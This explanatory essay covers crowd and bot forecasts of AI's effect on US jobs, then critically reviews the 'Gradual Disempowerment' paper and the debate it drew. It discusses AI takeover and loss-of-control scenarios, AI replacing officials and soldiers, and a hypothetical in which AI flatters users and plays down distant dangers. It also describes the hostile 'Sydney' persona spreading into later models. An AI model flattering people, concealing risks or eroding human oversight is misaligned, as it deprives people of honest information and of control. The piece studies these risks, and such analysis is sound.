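In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked about labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. This share can fall while the number of jobs grows, so the results don't translate directly into the Hub's figures. The median economist expected participation to fall from 62.6% in early 2025 to 61% by 2030 and 58.3% by 2050, and superforecasters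 gave almost the same figure for 2050.

The direction matches the Hub's, but Karger and colleagues describe the declines by 2030 as consistent with an ageing population, whereas Metaculus attributes most of its forecast changes to AI. Economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario they expected a much larger effect, with participation at 55% in 2050. Karger and colleagues caution that the difference between the scenarios is not purely the effect of AI, because a world with rapid AI progress would differ from one with slow progress in other ways too.

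In one respect the survey comes closer than the Hub to what Turan asked for in 2024. Karger and colleagues asked about six policies, whereas the Hub's two conditions, economic growth and a halt in AI progress, are not choices that a governor or a college can make. In the rapid scenario, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, economists expected a retraining programme to raise participation by one percentage point, or about 2.76 million people, and a universal basic income to lower it by two points. Asking directly for each policy's effect avoided confusing a sign of an outcome with its cause. But nobody can score the answers, because nobody will ever observe the same economy both with and without a policy.

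### How much weight the Hub can bear

In June, Metaculus put the median number of forecasters per question at 27. By December it was 38, with a range from 25 to 63. That is a small crowd for questions about a whole economy, and it will be a long time before anyone knows how accurate it is. In 2031, Metaculus will pay $10,000 in prizes for accuracy on the nearer questions, and in 2036 it will pay $20,000 for accuracy on the later ones. The 2027 questions could serve as Turan's short-term proxies, but the median forecast for total employment that year is no change. Optimists and pessimists about 2035 could both accept that forecast.

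The combined forecast also has a wide spread around its median. In December the middle half of the forecast for 2035 ran from −11.3% to +4.5%, so forecasters saw more than a one-in-four chance that jobs would grow faster than the Bureau projects. Among the five Pros, Ľuboš Saloky expected a fall of about 11% once people who give up looking for work are included, because AI replaces labour and mainly benefits the owners of capital. Patrick Molgaard expected a slower process, noting that the number of photographic process workers took five years to halve even after digital cameras had made their work obsolete.

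Saloky and Molgaard disagree more about how the economy will respond to AI than about AI itself. Likewise, Karger and colleagues found that their experts disagreed more about the economic effects of highly capable AI than about how soon it would arrive. New AI models will therefore do little to settle the argument. Evidence about how quickly employers reorganise their work would be more useful.

There is no public example yet of a decision that the Hub changed. Metaculus has had more success with disease. Turan says its forecasts informed how hospitals allocated resources during the covid pandemic, and in 2024 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) included crowd probabilities in its outlook for the respiratory disease season for the first time. The CDC had a specific need and received regular forecasts from eight Pros about the next few months. The Hub, by contrast, serves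 everyone from school leavers to legislators, and none of its questions covers what would happen if one of these users acted differently.

### Reasoning that people cannot check

Bots could now give the Taiwanese official as many reasons as they wanted. Turan pointed out in 2024 that an AI system could write a research paper explaining its forecast for a few cents. He fears that such reasoning will seem sound without being correct, and will be too hard for people to scrutinise. The official would then feel able to act on the 40% forecast with no better grounds than before. Turan thinks epistemic security would have failed if people came to defer to bots in this way.

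Metaculus's tournaments for AI forecasters do little to prevent it. Bots must post their reasoning, but Metaculus scores only their forecasts, so developers gain nothing by making a bot's explanation honest or easy to test. Developers may also keep their methods private.

One of Turan's safeguards is Metaculus's open-source code, which a dozen organisations had copied by February 2025. Anyone can now check how the site scores and combines forecasts, but the code doesn't show how a private bot, or the commercial language model behind it, produced its forecast.

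He also wants many independent forecasters and platforms that use different methods. He argued for this when Labenz asked him about the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty software update disabled computers around the world. Variety limits the damage from a single error, and disagreement can alert people that something is wrong. But bots that share a language model add little variety.

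Inspectable models address the problem more directly. Turan would have a language model turn a question into an explicit mathematical model, with its variables, assumptions and constraints written out. One constraint might be that spending on all projects cannot exceed the budget. Software would calculate the forecast from this model, and a person could change an assumption and see how the forecast changed. This approach would also catch the kind of incoherent answers he saw bots give to linked questions. Turan is still pursuing the idea, and MATS lists modelling the world with language models and formal verification among the subjects he supervises.

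Software can check whether a forecast follows from a model's assumptions, but not whether the assumptions are true or complete. In the retraining example, a model that left out the severity of the slump could be consistent and still lead to a recommendation against a programme that works. Someone who knew about labour markets would have to notice the omission, but a model of a whole economy might contain more assumptions than any one person could review.

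## The "Gradual Disempowerment" paper

Officials who relied on forecasts they couldn't check would lose some control over one kind of decision. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose control in a similar way over the whole economy, culture and government. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud released it as a preprint in January 2025. A version appeared that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a leading AI conference, under the title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

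Kulveit and Douglas contributed equally as lead authors, and Duvenaud credits Kulveit with developing the ideas about culture. No passage is attributed to Turan alone. He lists gradual disempowerment among the subjects he supervises at MATS, but adds that he has no personal interest in publishing papers and prefers to apply theory to real problems.

### The argument

"Gradual Disempowerment," by Kulveit and colleagues, describes a catastrophe that happens gradually, as people keep replacing other people with AI because each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it. No AI system has to seek power, and AI doesn't have to improve in a sudden leap. Most scenarios for an AI catastrophe instead involve a sudden event, such as AI systems seizing power or someone using AI to build a weapon.

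"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the claim that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well, though not automatically. People control them explicitly by voting, striking or refusing to buy a product. Companies also need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so both have reasons to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than explicit control, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

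If AI did most human work better and more cheaply, companies and governments would no longer depend on people for it. People's explicit control over them would weaken too, because a strike achieves nothing when the employer doesn't need the strikers, and boycotters with no money to spend have little effect. Companies and governments would then follow whatever incentives were left. Some of those incentives already harm people, and AI would make these institutions better at following them.

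In the economy, people lose influence as their wages fall. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and pay has taken a steady share of about 60% for over a century, so the economy mostly consists of people producing things for other people. Once one company can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power, its competitors have to do the same or lose business. Wages fall, people have less to spend, and companies earn more by supplying other AI-run companies than by selling to humans. Students and employers may speed this up by no longer investing in skills they expect AI to take over.

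Rising pay would not rule this out. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. People might also get richer for a long time while their share of the economy shrank. The serious danger comes later, if AI-run companies outbid people for land and energy, leaving some unable to afford necessities.

Economists often reply that people can always find some work worth paying for, even if machines are better at everything. Duvenaud accepts this in principle in an interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours (recorded in August 2025 and published in January 2026). But he thinks employers may not find people worth the trouble, just as they would not want to hire a 12-year-old for a dollar an hour.

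The argument about culture treats beliefs and customs as things that spread and compete, somewhat as genes do. Until now they have needed people to hold and spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he says rejected both violence and sex. If AI systems come to write, recommend and read most of what circulates, an idea could spread without benefiting any human.

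Kulveit and colleagues see an early case in "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, a model from another company, then behaved like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, though, and people did much of the spreading.

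Oil-funded governments are the closest precedent for how AI could affect the state. They depend less on their taxpayers and tend to be less responsive to them, and governments funded by taxes on AI profits could become less responsive too. AI could also replace officials, police and soldiers, who can now refuse an order or stand aside while a hated government falls. Elections might continue, but governments would lose less by ignoring voters.

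### How losses spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the economy, culture and the state can do harm as easily as good, so people can't rely on a healthy state to repair a failing economy or a healthy culture to restrain a bad state. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes.

Fixes can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a basic income. People get their spending power back, but they now depend for food on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If they win stronger democratic rights to protect the payments, policy becomes more exposed to AI-made culture, which can change what voters want.

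The loss could be irreversible because people would no longer have the usual means of correcting a mistake. Those who noticed late could not achieve much by striking, withholding taxes or rising up against automated police. A country that gave up AI to protect its citizens might fall behind those that did not. Kulveit and colleagues call this an existential catastrophe because people with no influence over resources might eventually be unable to get enough to live on.

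Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to stage coups, published a detailed critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He was unsure why the three systems should make each other worse, since they serve people fairly well today and might equally keep each other doing so. One of the paper's authors replied that the feedback between them could easily go the other way. That is true, but then feedback alone can't explain why the systems would stop serving people well. Something must first push them away from people, and in the paper that is mostly competition.

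The least secure step in the paper's argument is the one from lost influence to extinction. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would not keep some small share of the wealth forever. According to Wiblin's written summary, he still puts a 70–80% chance on "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values. That estimate is his own and presumably includes faster disasters, since he thinks the most likely future is some gradual disempowerment followed by a quicker loss of control.

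### Would loyal AI systems protect people?

The argument is meant to hold even if AI systems do what their owners want. People could then ask their AI systems to warn them of the danger and help them keep power. Davidson thinks this would mostly work. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite obedient AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. He finds it hard to see how presidents and heads of AI companies would lose control of systems built to obey them.

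In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit says he expects a government's AI to serve the government as an institution. He thinks the people nominally in charge of a large organisation often serve the organisation more than they direct it, and that such leaders would end up approving whatever the AI proposed. If the AI instead obeyed the president personally, he argues, the country would be turning into a dictatorship, and officials and citizens would resist. Davidson asks why leaders would not foresee this loss of control and change the AI's goals. They disagree partly about how much control leaders have over their organisations today, which researchers could study without waiting for better AI.

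Duvenaud adds that ordinary people may never get AI systems that are fully loyal to them. Everyone agrees that AI should not help build bombs, but a government could also forbid it from helping to organise an effective protest. This is a serious worry, but it fits Davidson's view at least as well as the paper's, because a government that keeps the most capable AI for itself concentrates power without its leaders losing any.

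Davidson also made the best case he could for the other side. In it, customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers. Because more candid systems make companies look bad, the companies stop selling them and eventually fool themselves too. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought it unlikely. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and he thinks this may well carry over to questions they can't check.

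He also doubts that handing decisions to AI is necessarily a loss, since a well-designed system might look after people's interests better than they do. Duvenaud partly agrees. He expects even a good future to involve handing over most decisions, as long as people would approve of the results if asked.

### Ownership and votes

People who lose their wages can still have an income. Davidson points out that humans own the companies, so if AI systems earn no wages, the profits go to humans. A government could also tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and require them to invest it and live on the returns. Without such measures, he expects wealth to become very concentrated, though humans would still own it.

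Duvenaud answers with the example of the English aristocracy, who had land and political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. He saw a similar problem in 2025, when ordinary investors had no direct way to buy into private AI companies such as Anthropic. Both examples show how people can miss out on growth, but not how they could lose everything. As Duvenaud understands it, the aristocrats became only a little poorer.

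His stronger point is that someone who lives entirely on investments can't rebuild lost savings from wages the way a worker can. Ownership would therefore matter more than it does now, while the courts and governments that enforce it would need most owners less.

Kulveit and Duvenaud also use the example of kings. Britain still collects taxes in the monarch's name, although the monarch no longer has a real say in how the government spends them. They conclude that formal power can outlast real power. A commenter on Davidson's post objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed before later monarchs gave up their remaining power without a fight. On that reading, the history looks more like the violent takeover that the paper sets aside.

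People might also keep the vote for a while. Duvenaud contrasts Saudi Arabia, where the ruling family distributes oil money and tolerates little opposition, with Norway, where a strong democratic government shared the wealth. Norway's example suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall if they exist before it arrives. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so their example can't show what happens to a democracy that needs none of this from its citizens.

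### Does competition force the outcome?

Duvenaud's best historical example of the effects of competition is Prussia. According to an account he takes from the political scientist Allan Dafoe, Prussia began educating its people in the 18th century because mass armies with muskets were beating older kinds of army and needed trained men. The elite disliked the change but had to accept it. Duvenaud argues that if military competition helped to produce educated and freer citizens, it could also reverse those gains once machines fight better than people.

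He also gives the modern example of New Brunswick, a Canadian province that in August 2025 banned people from walking in the woods because of the fire risk but still allowed industrial activity. A temporary emergency rule is weak evidence about the future of democracy, but it fits his claim that people keep more freedom when the economy needs them to have it.

Wiblin doubted that rivalry between countries would be fierce enough to make a prime minister take away civil rights. Davidson objects more precisely that competition may force a business owner to let AI run the business unchecked, but gives the owner no reason to let the AI keep the profits. The paper makes a good case that people will hand over decisions, but a weaker one that they will hand over ownership.

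*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the assumption, which "Gradual Disempowerment" shares with other gradual scenarios, that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. AI companies depend on investors, supply chains and political consent, and a country where wages had collapsed might stop providing these long before disempowerment was complete.

### Could people coordinate to stop it?

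Davidson thinks the countries and companies leading in AI could coordinate fairly easily because there are only a few of them. They deal with each other repeatedly, so each can punish the others for breaking an agreement, and AI could help them negotiate. He also thinks a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, so they should work on faster dangers first.

Duvenaud's counterexample is the First World War. People could see it coming, and their attempts to prevent it may have made it more likely. One of his co-authors pointed out that parties who would all gain from a deal can still fail to agree on how to divide the gains. Davidson himself thought of a technical obstacle. A country might want its own AI to inspect a rival's AI before trusting the rival's promises, but the rival would not let in an AI that it had not inspected first.

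Duvenaud expects AI to make coordination easier eventually. But people coordinate badly now, while they have a lot of influence, and he worries that they may have little left by the time they can coordinate well. If he is right, waiting is risky even though disempowerment is gradual, because people have to act while companies and governments still need them.

### What the evidence can show

"Gradual Disempowerment" depends on AI replacing nearly all human workers, which has not happened. Most people still live by their work, and the forecasts that Frazier and Turan discussed in May 2026 were for only a small fall in US employment by 2035. The paper's central claim is therefore untested, though not refuted, since its argument concerns later decades.

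More recent signs of change have appeared in culture. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it tried to retire an older model, GPT-4o. Many users were so intensely attached to GPT-4o that the company could not ignore their outcry. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that nobody had planned this, and took it as an early sign that people will campaign for resources to go to AI systems. He conceded that it was not disempowerment in itself, because people wanted more of GPT-4o and got it.

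The episode fits Davidson's view of culture well. He argues that AI may produce most culture, but that people with money will still decide what sells. Kulveit objects that culture also shapes what people want. He points to anonymous social media accounts, run from India and Pakistan, that often influence right-wing debate in the United States even though the people running them have almost no economic power. That is a fair objection to treating tastes as fixed, but because people run those accounts, the example is not evidence that humans have lost control of culture.

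Research on how individuals use chatbots has a similar limit. If researchers found that many people let a chatbot choose their job, partner or candidate, that would be evidence of dependence, and perhaps of bad decisions, but not that employers or governments need those people less. Workers who ask a chatbot about everything can still strike, and a chatbot can replace workers who have never used one. Testing the argument requires studying institutions as well as users.

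### What the authors propose

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to build such tests. Economists could measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and count how many major corporate decisions AI makes. Others could track how much popular content people still create. They could also track how complex legislation has become, as a rough guide to whether citizens can understand it. Laws were hard to follow long before AI, so these measures would need careful interpretation.

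Governments could also limit AI's influence directly by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue to support people. Kulveit and colleagues regard these mostly as stopgaps. The more profit a rule costs companies, the more they gain by getting around it, and a country that adopts strict rules alone may fall behind its rivals.

Other proposals to strengthen people's own control include faster and more representative democratic processes, a requirement that people can understand what AI produces in fields such as law and science, and AI delegates that represent individuals and can keep up with other AI systems. The delegates would help only if they were loyal, which again raises Duvenaud's worry about what governments will allow.

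The most ambitious proposal is to align whole systems of people and AI with human interests, which Kulveit and colleagues call "ecosystem alignment". For now, this is a research problem. They acknowledge that nobody has a compelling picture of how highly capable AI could coexist with meaningful human influence, or a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. According to *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary that welcomed the paper, all the known options "seem horrible, perhaps unthinkably so".

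"Gradual Disempowerment" covers forecasting and collective decision-making, which take up most of Turan's work, in one item of a list. Kulveit and colleagues recommend investing in forecasting tools such as conditional prediction markets, and in tools for cooperation and bargaining, so that people can anticipate developments and steer them. They give no design for these tools and no evidence that they would work. Conditional markets would have the same trouble separating cause from correlation as Metaculus's conditional questions. A bet on permanent disempowerment also couldn't be settled in time for anyone to use the answer.

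Duvenaud gives these tools a larger role. He says in the extracts Wiblin published that people need much better forecasting, governance and coordination before they lose influence. He adds that hardly anyone opposes better institutions, but too few people are thinking about how to design them with language models, or for stakes this high.

Better forecasts would help most if people failed to see the danger. If they saw it but still could not agree on what to do, as in Duvenaud's example of the First World War, the bargaining tools would help more. Talk to the City can help a union work out what its members want, but its bargaining power still comes from members having work to withhold.
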